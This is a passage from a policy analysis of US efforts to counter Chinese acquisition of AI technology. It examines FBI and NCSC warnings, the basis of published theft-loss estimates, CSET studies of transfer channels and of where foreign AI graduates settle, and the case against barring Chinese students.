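The FBI also warned the organisations it thought China would target. In January 2019 it published a leaflet for universities, *China: The Risk to Academia*, and it produced a similar one for companies. In the university leaflet, the FBI said that the vast majority of the 1.4 million foreign students and academics then in the United States posed no threat. But it warned that the Chinese government used some students and professors as "non-traditional collectors", people outside the intelligence services who gather information for a foreign government, sometimes without knowing it.

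The leaflet's list of likely targets includes results before publication, research data, laboratory techniques, prototypes, source code and passwords. AI is not on the list, though an AI laboratory would have most of these things. The FBI was especially concerned about research that the government might later classify, because a foreign state could obtain it most easily before it was classified. It said foreign states could obtain research through talent programmes, visiting scholars, donations, joint research, conference invitations and foreign travel, as well as hacking. It acknowledged that nearly all of these were also legitimate opportunities.

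The FBI told universities to check the background of partners, watch their own networks for unusual activity, escort visitors and report suspicions without alerting the suspect. Its signs of a possible insider threat included hiding foreign contacts and taking classified material home, but also insisting on working in private and taking short, unexplained trips abroad. The advice was hard to apply because many honest researchers would show one or two of these signs.

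The evidence in the leaflet is uneven. One example is a convincing case of illegal export: an American professor took controlled data from an Air Force drone project to China on a laptop. In another, prosecutors charged a Chinese researcher with economic espionage over a missing cancer compound, but he pleaded guilty only to accessing a computer without authorisation. The FBI also cited a Chinese journal that had found "unreasonable" copying in about 31 percent of its papers. That shows poor publishing standards but has little bearing on whether Chinese researchers were stealing unpublished American work.

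The leaflet reached many campuses. The Associated Press asked more than 50 universities for their correspondence with the FBI, and the records it received included copies of the leaflet, Courthouse News reported. Senior FBI officials told the AP that they wanted universities to protect their research and look out for suspicious behaviour, and that they were not encouraging universities to monitor researchers by nationality, according to MPR News (2019). A warning about one country was still bound to draw attention to people from that country, even though Wray and the leaflet made clear that most of them had done nothing wrong.

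In a September 2020 bulletin for universities, the FBI (2020) warned that China was sending military officers, who hid their rank, to the United States as students or visiting scholars. Its first example was Ye Yanqing, whom Wray had earlier described as a Chinese army officer at Boston University. According to an FBI notice about the case, her devices held both instructions from other officers and a paper on a model for interpreting data for military use. Few, if any, of the FBI's other public examples from universities were more closely related to AI.

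### The 2021 counterintelligence paper

In October 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) announced that it would focus its advice to companies and universities on a few technologies that might decide whether the United States remained the leading superpower. The NCSC's *Protecting Critical and Emerging U.S. Technologies from Foreign Threats* lists AI, the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology), autonomous systems, quantum technology and semiconductors. It treats China as the main threat and Russia as the second.

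The NCSC said that foreign countries were targeting "human talent, intellectual property, and R&D related to AI" to improve their own abilities. It also warned that an adversary could corrupt the data an AI system depends on or cut off access to it. The China section describes "legal, quasi-legal, and illegal" methods, ranging from intelligence services and front companies to investment and joint research. The NCSC gave no cases or numbers for AI. It described AI research only as a target, but said that foreign countries "have stolen" important biotechnology research and that spying had caused "substantial losses" in semiconductors.

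The steps it recommended to organisations were much the same for all five sectors:

- identify the organisation's "crown jewels" and protect them first;
- examine suppliers, partners and investors, and set minimum security standards for them;
- involve the hiring and purchasing departments in security planning;
- install software updates, require more than a password to log in, separate networks and keep logs;
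- set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep a record of unexplained events.

The NCSC told individuals to learn the risks of foreign talent programmes, ignore online invitations from strangers and leave their devices at home when they travelled.

This was sensible advice for any company with secrets, but it did not specify which assets an AI laboratory most needed to protect. The paper does not mention trained models or their weights, although OpenAI had by then been guarding GPT-3's weights for more than a year. A laboratory that followed the advice might have protected its weights well, but it would have had to work out for itself that they were a top priority.

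SecurityWeek reported that the centre's acting director, Michael Orlando, declined to call for new restrictions or bans when he presented the paper to reporters. The discussion of threats in the NCSC's later guide for universities, *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), is still mostly about recruitment, joint research and students.

### Where the loss estimates came from

Officials often added an estimate of what theft cost the United States. Brown and Singh used $300 billion a year in their Pentagon study. The FBI's university leaflet gives $225 billion to $600 billion, and the National Security Commission on AI later used such figures. These estimates trace back to the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group usually called the IP Commission. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China, chaired it.

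In its first report, in 2013, the IP Commission put annual losses at more than $300 billion, about as much as the United States then exported to Asia. Its members reviewed earlier studies, judged that these missed much of the damage, and chose a comparison that conveyed the scale they thought likely, rather than adding up known thefts. One of the more careful earlier studies, a survey of companies by the US International Trade Commission, put losses from infringement in China at about $48 billion in 2009, with a range of $14 billion to $90 billion.

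The IP Commission's 2017 update had a more explicit calculation, which added three kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | How the IP Commission calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | Assumed that 20% of estimated sales of fakes replaced sales of real goods |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | Assumed a loss of 0.1% of US economic output |
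| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | Took 1% to 3% of US economic output |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

Trade secrets make up about 80 percent of the low total and 90 percent of the high one. The 1 to 3 percent came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a group that promotes intellectual property protection. Its researchers could not observe trade secret theft directly, since companies often do not know about it or report it. They instead inferred a plausible range from the size of other things, including research spending, corruption, fraud and drug trafficking. The size of the drug trade does not show how many designs leave American companies, and the economist Stephen Roach criticised the method in 2018 as a dubious basis for accusing China.

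The numbers also cover more than the transfer of technology to China. They include counterfeit handbags, unlicensed office software, and theft by people from every country, including Americans who steal for American competitors. The IP Commission called China the worst offender, partly because most of the counterfeits that US customs seized came from there and from Hong Kong, but such seizures are a poor guide to who steals trade secrets.

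People dropped these limits when they repeated the figure. In the FBI leaflet, the figure comes directly after the statement that China is the world's main infringer of intellectual property, so a reader could easily take it as China's share. The Washington Times (2020) attributed the whole $225 billion to $600 billion to Chinese theft. Estimates also vary greatly with the definition of theft. An earlier FBI estimate put the cost of secrets that insiders had stolen and given to hostile foreign governments at $13 billion, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra.

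Wray was more careful in 2020, at least at first. He told Mead that he had no exact number, but that every figure he had seen was "breathtaking". He then suggested extrapolating from the $1 billion Oklahoma petroleum case to his thousand or so investigations. That would give about $1 trillion if the typical case were as large as one of the biggest he could name. The calculation also counts the value of a stolen secret as the owner's loss, but the owner still has the secret and loses money only if someone else uses it to compete. In the Oklahoma case, the FBI arrested Tan before he could leave the country, and the court ordered him to pay his employer $150,000.

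Trade secret theft may well cost the United States many billions of dollars a year, but the IP Commission's estimated range is too uncertain to show whether the problem was growing or how much any policy would save. The range also doesn't include a separate figure for AI.

### What later cases show about methods

In ITIF's 2025 review, the former intelligence analyst Darren Tromblay sorted known cases into hacking, theft by insiders and the use of US-based companies. He called insiders the "most damaging" of these. The review describes many insider cases in detail, but it does not compare the losses from each method. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, because the FBI can arrest an engineer at an American airport much more easily than a hacker in Shanghai.

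Hackers had broken into technology companies well before Wray's warnings. In 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its source code. They got in after an employee clicked on a link in a message. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that their governments would not support hacking companies for commercial gain. The security company FireEye counted fewer than 10 break-ins by Chinese groups in mid-2016, down from 60 in early 2013, but later indictments showed that state-backed hacking had continued.

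A Chinese intelligence officer used a university to invite an engineer at GE Aviation to lecture in China, then asked him for a list of the files on his work computer. When the officer travelled to Belgium in 2018 to collect more, the authorities there arrested him. Some former FBI officials had described Chinese collection as thousands of people each picking up a little of whatever they came across. Tromblay argued instead that cases like this one, and the several thefts from Apple's car project, looked planned. These cases fit Tromblay's description better, though a few prosecutions cannot show how most collection worked.

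In the third group, the cases closest to AI research involved ordinary business ties. In Beijing, employees of the self-driving truck company TuSimple routinely used their access to a shared code repository to download source code that engineers in the United States had written. Tromblay also counted Baidu's research centre in Silicon Valley as a risk, because American researchers who joined it might bring secrets from earlier employers. He gave no example of anyone at the centre doing so, and hiring experienced people is not in itself theft.

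Tromblay recommended that the government put more effort into preventing theft, because investigations take years and usually begin after the secret has been stolen. By October 2025 the FBI had fewer people for either task. The Washington Post reported that month that the bureau had moved about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, including some from counterintelligence and cybercrime.

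## CSET's 2019 survey of the channels China used

In September 2019 CSET published a survey by Hannas and Chang that drew on what Chinese institutions wrote about themselves, whereas the FBI's public evidence came mostly from criminal cases. Hannas and Chang found that China was using the same channels for AI that it had used for decades to obtain other foreign technology, and they judged that the main ones were legal. The survey was CSET's first report, and its later studies of Chinese technology transfer built on it.

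### Sources and classification

William Hannas had managed the CIA's use of openly available Chinese material on science and technology. For the survey, he and Huey-meei Chang read government plans, notices from ministries and cities, job advertisements, and the websites of companies, laboratories and professional associations, nearly all in Chinese. They started from a list of channels known from other technologies and looked for recent AI examples of each. They called the examples representative and did not try to find them all.

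Chinese officials publish a good deal about these channels, because a city that wants engineers to return has to tell them what it offers. But organisations exaggerate their successes and don't publicise thefts. A survey of what they publish could show that a channel was open for AI, but not how much knowledge passed through it.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Transfers that break no law in the country the technology comes from | University enrolment, conferences, joint research, company purchases, venture funds, study of patents |
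| Illegal | Transfers that do break the law | Spying, hacking, theft by insiders, breach of secrecy agreements, wilful patent infringement |
| Extralegal | Transfers through organisations whose dealings outsiders do not normally see | Talent programmes, technology transfer centres, parks for returning scholars, professional associations, recruitment websites |

The extralegal class reflects outsiders' uncertainty about whether a transfer was legal, since any particular transfer either breaks a law or does not. It would include both a professor in a talent programme who lectures in Shanghai on published methods and another who sends an employer's private code. It also includes the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body that collects foreign technical documents, although collecting published papers is plainly lawful. The illegal class is also imprecise, because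 it includes reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works), which US trade secret law generally allows.

Hannas and Chang could not compare the lawful practices with espionage. They wrote in a note that documented cases of spying, "if they exist at all", were beyond the scope of an unclassified study, although at least one relevant case, the 2018 theft from Apple's self-driving car project, was already public. The judgement that the main practices were legal is still plausible for 2019, because so much AI research was free to download and the United States controlled few AI products. Smuggling has come back since Washington tightened its technology controls, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*.

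### Why early access to ideas mattered

China's foreign technology programmes first sought particular components for weapons and other products, then the technology for making those components, and finally the basic science behind new inventions. Hannas and Chang thought AI belonged to this last stage. An AI algorithm is an abstract method, so a person who understands it can write a new program without seeing the original, and a transfer may involve no equipment or files. They concluded that China's success in AI depended on learning of new developments early, which made contact with researchers more valuable than a finished product. They also warned that such transfers would be harder to notice, because the people involved had less need to meet in person.

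CSET's 2019 survey gave no example of an AI method that reached China before publication. Researchers in 2019 commonly posted their papers within months of finishing the work, so early news of a method would usually have given a Chinese laboratory only a short lead. Contact between researchers mattered more for tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that papers leave out, but its transfer is very difficult to document. CSET's *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023) still listed such transfers only as a possibility.

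### The evidence in numbers

The figure for talent programmes came from a web search. The Thousand Talents Program had stopped publishing lists of the people it selected, so Hannas and Chang searched for its name together with terms for AI fields and stopped at 100 examples. The people they found came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically university professors, including some heads of department. Some had received money from both the US and Chinese governments, including a few grants from the US Department of Defense. The sample is good evidence that the programme recruited established AI researchers, but because the search stopped at 100, it cannot show how many were recruited. The survey also does not describe what they did in China.

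The Chinese government's interest in AI was growing. Each year, China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security called for scholars abroad who wanted to return and start companies, and listed up to ten fields. AI was eighth on the list for 2018 and second for 2019, behind advanced equipment manufacturing. The order may not be a strict ranking, but AI rose soon after the State Council's July 2017 plan, as one would expect if the ministry was following the plan.

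The investment figure is the least reliable. Hannas and Chang cited CB Insights for 641 Chinese "AI tech investments" in the United States between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion, which they said included robotics and virtual reality. Brown and Singh, also using CB Insights data, had counted only about an eighth as many deals in AI companies, so the larger total probably covers American technology companies of many kinds.

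Company laboratories were easier to verify. Microsoft had run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, Google had opened an AI centre there in late 2017, and Amazon announced an AI institute in Shanghai in 2018. IBM had laboratories in both cities. Among Chinese companies, Baidu had opened AI laboratories in Silicon Valley in 2013 and 2018, and Tencent had opened one in Seattle in 2017. Alibaba was recruiting AI staff near Seattle and in Silicon Valley. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had a health laboratory in New Jersey and worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IBM closed its research operations in China in 2024, and Amazon closed its Shanghai laboratory in 2025.

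### From a recruitment notice to a start-up park

The channel that Hannas and Chang described most fully leads from a government call to a subsidised company in China. For an AI researcher in the United States, it would work roughly like this:

1. The State Council makes AI a national priority, and ministries write it into their own programmes.
2. A ministry or city publishes a call for start-up founders with AI skills. Chinese consulates and technology brokerage websites spread the call abroad.
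3. The researcher applies. Applicants normally need a foreign master's degree or doctorate and "independent intellectual property rights" to a technology that could sell.
4. The researcher may also meet Chinese companies at a recruitment fair. The organisers of a large annual fair in Guangzhou sought AI experts in 2017, 2018 and 2019.
5. A successful applicant sets up a company in a park for returning scholars, often inside a larger high-tech zone, and develops the technology for sale.

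Hannas and Chang found start-ups in AI, machine learning or smart manufacturing at such parks in 22 places, from Hohhot in the north to Zhuhai in the south. They wrote that every case involved intellectual property from abroad or from research done abroad, but did not name the companies.

Whether this is legal depends on who owns the technology. A graduate who developed an idea independently is free to take it to Nanjing. But American universities and companies usually own what their employees invent, so a researcher who brought an employer's unpublished code could be guilty of theft. The condition about property rights may have discouraged such applicants or encouraged them to claim rights they did not have. Hannas and Chang did not know how strictly officials enforced the condition.

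The scale of such schemes is also uncertain. *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, 2020), a later CSET study, described 17 similar parks called Overseas Chinese Dream Gardens, which offered cheap offices and start-up grants that sometimes exceeded $140,000. The State Council said the parks had attracted more than 40,000 overseas businesses between 2015 and 2018, and that these employed "tens of thousands" of technology professionals from overseas. If both numbers are right, the average business employed very few of these professionals, and many of the businesses may have existed mainly on paper.

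### Access and gain

Showing that China gained from a channel would require knowing what a Chinese laboratory could do before and after the contact, and what it could have learned from published papers anyway. Hannas and Chang did not have this information. They wrote that they knew of no way to measure what either country gained from American companies' laboratories in China, and they said much the same about Chinese state investment in American AI research and about academic exchange.

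The closest thing to a record of completed transfers was a list of 6,570 "achievements" on the website of a Chinese talent exchange association. The list included human-computer interaction technology from Iowa State University and an AI camera, researched at the University of Alabama, that a company in Wuhan and Silicon Valley was selling. These entries are better evidence than a conference programme because someone claimed that a particular technology had moved. But the association had a reason to make its list long, and the survey does not record whether the universities had licensed the work.

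Hannas and Chang argued that the best evidence of the whole system's value was that China had caught up with other countries in many fields while using it. China was also investing heavily at home in those years. According to the survey, 43 Chinese universities founded AI colleges or institutes between 2015 and April 2019, 28 of them in 2018. Foreign knowledge and domestic spending probably both contributed, but the survey provides no way to separate their effects.

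Microsoft's Beijing laboratory shows why the balance is hard to judge, because it trained experts for China's industry and also produced research that benefited other countries. In 2015 four researchers there published residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and laboratories around the world adopted it. One of the four then joined Facebook in California, and another became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company.

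The survey is also inconsistent about how much of the network the Chinese government directed. In the body, Hannas and Chang called much of it disorganised and duplicative and said its coordination was an open question. In their conclusions, they wrote that the Chinese state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora had responded to AI "with agility and in lockstep". Their evidence fits the first description better, because it shows many cities and ministries copying the same national priorities, often in competition with one another.

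### Suspicion of Chinese professional associations

The phrase about lockstep matters because it includes the diaspora, about 60 million people. Many of the organisations in the extralegal class are clubs of Chinese engineers and scientists abroad. Hannas and Chang distinguished loose professional groups from those that might have to register as agents of a foreign government under US law. One group based in Virginia proposed two AI projects for the Chinese city of Tangshan in 2010 and eight in 2019. Even so, a reader could conclude that membership of any such club was a warning sign.

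Chinese American scholars complained of racial profiling the same month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leading Chinese American scholars decry racial profiling from Trump’s hard-line policies* (2019). They were criticising the Trump administration's policy toward China, not CSET. Speakers recalled Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist sympathies. That suspicion led Qian to take his considerable expertise to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile programme.

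Zweig and Kang (2020) challenged the US government's claims in more detail. They argued the evidence of mass theft through the Thousand Talents Program was weak, and that the usual offence was secretly drawing two salaries or holding grants from both countries. They agreed that part-time recruits transferred some technology through joint research, and that China should be more open about the programme. But they thought the US government's campaign was driving away Chinese-born scientists who preferred to stay in the United States.

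CSET's follow-up supported part of this criticism. Fedasiuk and Weinstein, whose draft Zweig reviewed, examined 208 Chinese professional associations around the world and found that 126, or 61 percent, advertised transferring technology to China. They could not tell which groups served the Chinese state and which were sharing knowledge as scientists normally do, and they noted that members might not know what their association advertised. Some associations showed signs of concealment. Of the 53 whose Chinese and English websites could be compared, 20 had left substantial passages out of the English version, and 19 of those 20 advertised technology transfer in Chinese.

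The 61 percent figure probably overstates technology transfer. Fedasiuk and Weinstein identified the groups by searching their websites for keywords, including general ones such as "exchange and cooperation", "overseas Chinese" and "Belt and Road Initiative". A social club could easily use one of these phrases without transferring any technology. They also took most of their sample from federations and schemes with links to the Chinese government, and acknowledged that it might not represent Chinese associations in general.

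Anna Puglisi, who co-wrote an earlier book on the subject with Hannas and commented on the draft of the 2019 survey, rejected the charge of profiling. On the podcast *China Tech PR War* (Intelligence Jumpstart, 2021), she said that China had stated openly for decades that it would use the technology it acquired for its military, and that its citizens and companies could not refuse to help. This is a fair defence of studying Chinese policy, but it does not show what any particular engineer in California is doing, and Chinese security law has much less power over someone who has settled there.

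Some of Hannas and Chang's explanations made the distinction harder to keep. They described Chinese technology transfer as less the output of a system than "the product of a particular mindset". In a later book chapter, *Chinese Technology Transfer*, they traced the practice to habits more than a century old, or older still "if one considers cognitive preferences". The survey did not need such broad claims about how Chinese people think, which are much harder to support than claims about a ministry's programme.

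In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) proposed extending foreign-agent registration to associations whose charters tied them to China's technology programmes. He also wanted to bar anyone with a federal research grant from belonging to such an association, regardless of nationality. A rule based on membership avoids singling people out by ancestry, but it would still affect scientists who had joined for job advice and never read the charter.

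### Why CSET thought allies mattered

If the United States restricted these channels alone, Chinese institutions could turn to other countries with similar expertise. Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020), in *Untangling the Web*, tried to measure how much of the activity already took place elsewhere. They used three kinds of data:

- **Scholarships:** China gives a yearly award of $6,000 to $10,000 to outstanding doctoral students and young researchers abroad who have no other Chinese government funding, partly to persuade them to return. Of about 2,500 winners from 2014 to 2018, a third were in the United States. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Britain had 7 to 9 percent each.
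- **Start-up competitions:** In two Chinese contests for technology entrepreneurs abroad, 55 to 60 percent of the winners came from outside the United States. Prizes in one of them, run by the city of Hangzhou, ranged from about $30,000 to $700,000.
- **Investment:** Chinese companies had invested $56.8 billion in foreign technology businesses since 2014, and $36.7 billion of it went to countries other than the United States.

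The data cover technology in general and do not list AI separately. They also do not show that the scholarship winners or start-up founders transferred anything sensitive. Imbrie and Fedasiuk said that few competition winners moved to China and that most of the investments probably involved no direct transfer of technology. The figures do support their narrower point that American restrictions would leave most of these routes open.

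They recommended that the United States share data on technology transfer with Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, France and Australia, and coordinate its reviews of foreign investment with allied governments. They thought chip-making equipment was still worth controlling, as Flynn had argued two months earlier, but they did not want to keep China from all technology. Machine learning algorithms, in their view, had already spread too widely to protect. It was less clear how far allies would cooperate. They cited a CSET survey in which 60 percent of officials said their governments had policies against the transfer of sensitive technology, but only 15 officials, from 11 countries and the European Union, had answered.

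### The survey's five recommendations

Hannas and Chang doubted that any mixture of persuasion and penalties would make China give up its methods. Their recommendations were therefore mostly about what the United States could do for itself:

1. **Collect more information.** A task force under the Director of National Intelligence would track transfers of AI and other technology on a much larger scale than CFIUS did, with staff who could read Chinese.
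2. **Set standards.** Experts from government, industry and universities would work out how to judge which transfers helped or harmed the country. The authors did not propose a list of forbidden technologies.
3. **Warn the people involved.** The NCSC would lead a campaign to inform companies, universities, foreign students and foreign governments of the risks. Its 2021 advice on AI and four other fields was a step in this direction.
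4. **Keep foreign talent.** Congress and the government would give AI students and researchers a clear path to permanent residence and citizenship, lift the limits on visas by country, and create a route for foreign founders of AI companies.
5. **Train more Americans.** Schools would teach pupils about AI early, and the government would offer scholarships and cheap loans for technical degrees.

The call for better information follows from the survey's weaknesses, since the survey could list channels but not measure them. The government seems to have made little progress in gathering it. Hannas told Congress in 2023 that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "pathetic", and he asked for a new centre to do this monitoring, preferably outside the intelligence agencies.

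Hannas and Chang proposed more immigration as a remedy for the loss of technology to China. They reasoned that the United States was short of AI experts and that those who settled there would help it prosper. But by their own account, talent programmes also had a "two bases" arrangement, in which recruits stayed abroad and sent information to China. A green card would not prevent that. The case for immigration depends on whether the work these researchers did in the United States was worth more than whatever some of them passed on. Hannas and Chang did not have the data to settle this. They had only a very rough estimate of 2,600 to 3,500 Chinese graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in AI-related fields in the United States, and no figure for how many of them stayed.

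## CSET's studies of where AI researchers went

In their 2018 Pentagon study, Brown and Singh assumed that "nearly all" Chinese graduates took their knowledge home. They estimated that Chinese citizens made up a quarter of US graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and reasoned that these students had no visas to stay after graduating. They cited no source for how many students left, though they did for how many came. Their point about visas was also misleading, because a STEM graduate could work in the United States for up to three years on a student visa and then look for an employer to sponsor a longer stay.

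CSET's Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues tested the claim for AI in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) by following the careers of about 2,000 people with recent AI doctorates from American universities. Around 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Among Chinese graduates, 91 percent were still there after five years, according to a Foreign Policy article that CSET quotes on its website. Zwetsloot wrote in Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* that the Pentagon study was wrong about Chinese graduates.

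### How CSET built its sample

Few universities award a doctorate specifically in AI, so CSET had to decide which graduates to count as AI researchers. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) describes the method. The team searched for dissertations that contained any of 100 keywords and removed false matches by hand. For the career study, it used CVs to record the jobs of people who had graduated between 2014 and 2018 from highly ranked programmes, such as those at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

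The five-year figures are based on the earliest of these graduates, the only ones who had been out of university that long when the study appeared. They had chosen their first jobs when China had far fewer openings in AI. CSET may also have missed some people who went home. When it later looked for graduates' email addresses, people working in China made up 17 percent of the graduates whose addresses it could not find and 1 percent of those whose addresses it found. If their CVs were as hard to find as their email addresses, the true stay rate was somewhat lower.

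Fewer than 20 percent of the foreign graduates who left the United States went to China. The large majority went to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. So out of 100 foreign AI graduates of all nationalities, fewer than 20 left within five years and fewer than four went to China.

The study also found no sign that more graduates were leaving. About 90 percent of the 2018 graduates stayed for their first job, much the same as in 2014. People who feared that departures were rising usually cited China's Ministry of Education, which reported that eight students came home in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. But Zwetsloot noted in Good Authority that the ministry counted students in every country, at every level and in every subject, and did not explain how it collected the numbers.

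The largest gap in CSET's study is its coverage of master's students. American universities were producing about 44,000 foreign master's graduates a year in AI-related fields but only about 3,000 foreign PhDs, and no government survey tracked where the master's graduates went. Later estimates for all subjects suggest that they leave much more often than PhDs do. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that about half of foreign master's graduates stay long term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the government, estimated that as many as 70,800 of the 104,000 foreign STEM graduates of 2021 would eventually leave.

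Brown and Singh wrote about graduate students in general, so CSET's result refutes their claim only for those with doctorates. If Chinese master's students behave like other foreign master's students, a large share do go home, though "nearly all" is still much too high. A master's student mostly takes courses and usually leaves with less unpublished research than someone who has spent five years in a laboratory.

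CSET's method also could not detect two kinds of contact that worried security officials. The study would not include a doctoral student from Beijing who spent a year as a visitor at Stanford, because that student would not receive an American degree. It would count a professor in Michigan who ran a second laboratory in Hangzhou every summer as having stayed in the United States.

### Graduates' plans and the count for all sciences

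In the winter of 2019–20, Aiken and colleagues surveyed AI graduates about their plans. They wrote to 2,325 people and received 254 complete replies, a response rate of 11 percent. Of the temporary residents working in the United States, 74 percent planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. Only 21 respondents were born in China, too few for a reliable estimate, and 71 percent of them saw some likelihood of returning there at some point. This is consistent with the 91 percent stay rate, since a person can think a move possible without planning one. The stay rate also covers only five years, not a whole career.

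Of the 43 survey respondents who had left the United States, 60 percent said job opportunities abroad had been extremely relevant to the decision, 57 percent said the same of family obligations, and a third said the same of the immigration system. Easier visas would probably have kept some of these people in the country, but many would have left anyway.

The largest count, published in April 2022, covered all the sciences. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot 2022) used a National Science Foundation survey of people with American doctorates. Of the about 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM PhDs in the United States between 2000 and 2015, 77 percent were living there in February 2017. Among the 55,000 Chinese graduates, 90 percent were. The paper concluded that fears of a "reverse brain drain" to China were largely unfounded, at least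 for PhDs.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* reports similar figures from the same foundation. The ten-year stay rate was 90 percent for Chinese science and engineering doctorate recipients from 2006 to 2008, and the five-year rate was 83 percent for those from 2011 to 2013.

The weakness of the 2022 study is that its data came from before the China Initiative, the pandemic and the visa restrictions of 2020, so they could not show whether these had driven people away. Corrigan and colleagues had looked at the foundation's 2019 survey and found the same overall stay rate. They did not rely on that survey because graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond, which could make stay rates look too high.

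*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and suggests that more people leave later on. It traced people with STEM PhDs from American universities through the addresses on their scientific papers. About 10 percent had left the country within five years and 25 percent within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent. These percentages include American citizens, who rarely emigrate and make up more than half of graduates. If nearly all the people who left were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates had left within 15 years.

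That is probably an upper limit for foreign graduates as a whole. Shvadron and colleagues included only people with at least five papers, which excluded many who joined American companies and stopped publishing. Chinese graduates also seem to have been unusually likely to stay. In the 2022 CSET study, 96 percent of those who finished in 2000 and 2001 were still in the United States about 16 years later.

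### The case against restricting Chinese students

Some politicians wanted to keep Chinese students out of American science. In a 2021 article that CSET republished, Zwetsloot and Zachary Arnold replied that the risk of theft was real but that a ban would harm the United States far more than it would protect it.

Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, had suggested that perhaps one in a thousand Chinese STEM students and scholars was a bad actor, which would be about 120 of the roughly 120,000 Chinese students in American STEM programmes. Zwetsloot and Arnold argued that a ban would also exclude all the others, and that most of those who earned doctorates would otherwise have stayed to work for American universities and companies. China would gain some of the people the United States turned away, and its officials already complained about losing so many. Zwetsloot and Arnold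 cited a 2019 study in which three-quarters of the world's top Chinese-born AI researchers worked outside China.

They also doubted that a ban would stop much theft. Students could go to Britain, Australia or Japan and learn the same methods. Almost 90 percent of American research and development took place outside universities, and senior scientists and engineers usually held the most valuable secrets.

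Zwetsloot and colleagues, quoted in Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), also warned that even a short period in which other countries were more attractive could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences". The warning is plausible because students follow well-known professors and companies open offices where they can hire.

Shvadron and colleagues provide some support from patents. American patent holders accounted for about 70 percent of the patent citations to papers that scientists wrote before leaving the United States, and about 50 percent of those to papers they wrote afterwards. The new home country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. American companies therefore continued to use much of the departed scientists' work, and used it more than companies in the scientists' new country did. But patent citations measure the use of published science, so they are not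 evidence about secret code.

This argument and its later versions accommodated security measures. CSET's 2019 study proposed closer cooperation with allies and a law to make foreign talent recruitment more transparent. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, supported tighter controls on sensitive work with military uses but called exclusion by nationality a form of self-harm.

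### Why a high stay rate did not settle the matter

People who worried about leaks could fairly reply that scientists who stayed abroad could still send know-how to China, as Hannas and Chang and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC 2020), which advises Congress, had both pointed out. Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the U.S* (2022) raised part-time appointments as a caveat to CSET's figures. Jack Corrigan, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the government should be wary of "specific ties" to any country, not only China.

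A high stay rate could even increase the possible loss from a single person. A student who goes home straight after a doctorate takes mostly work that is published or soon will be, while someone who stays and works at a company for ten years may learn its unreleased code and which of its experiments failed. According to CSET's 2019 study, about 60 percent of foreign AI graduates joined companies.

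The stay rate is a poor measure of leakage, as an example shows. Suppose 100 Chinese citizens finish AI doctorates in the United States, and five years later 91 live there and 9 in China. One unit is what a Chinese laboratory gains from the ordinary skills of one returning graduate. All the amounts are invented.

| What happens | Gain to China from the 9 who returned | Gain to China from the 91 who stayed | Total |
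|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who stayed passes anything on | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Five who stayed also work part-time in China, worth 2 units each | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| One who stayed sends an employer's secret code to China, worth 50 units | 9 | 50 | 59 |

The stay rate is 91 percent in every row, but China gains more than six times as much in the last row as in the first. Estimating the leakage would require knowing what each person had learned and passed on, but CSET knew only where people worked.

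The stay rate is more useful for judging a ban. Suppose the work of each person who stays is worth 10 units to the United States. If the government had refused all 100 students, the country would have lost 910 units to prevent a leak worth at most 59. For the ban to break even, the stolen code would have to be worth about 900 units, as much as the work of 90 researchers. If only one student in a thousand is a thief, as Evanina suggested, the government would have to turn away 1,000 students to stop one theft, and the code would have to be worth the work of about 900 researchers.

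The calculation makes some assumptions that favour admitting students. It counts a unit gained by China as equal to a unit lost by the United States, though a defence official might weigh China's gain more heavily. It also assumes that nobody else would take the empty places. Some people would, although CSET noted that the number of American graduate students in AI-related programmes had not grown since 1990. Other assumptions favour the ban, because the calculation leaves out what the excluded students would have learned elsewhere and the work some would have done for Chinese laboratories.

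A single secret might still be worth the work of hundreds of researchers. Its owner would then have strong reason to limit who can copy it, and those limits would also hinder an American employee willing to sell it. The risk of a very damaging theft is therefore a much better argument for protecting particular secrets, and for requiring researchers to disclose second jobs, than for refusing foreign students.

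### Who has left since 2019

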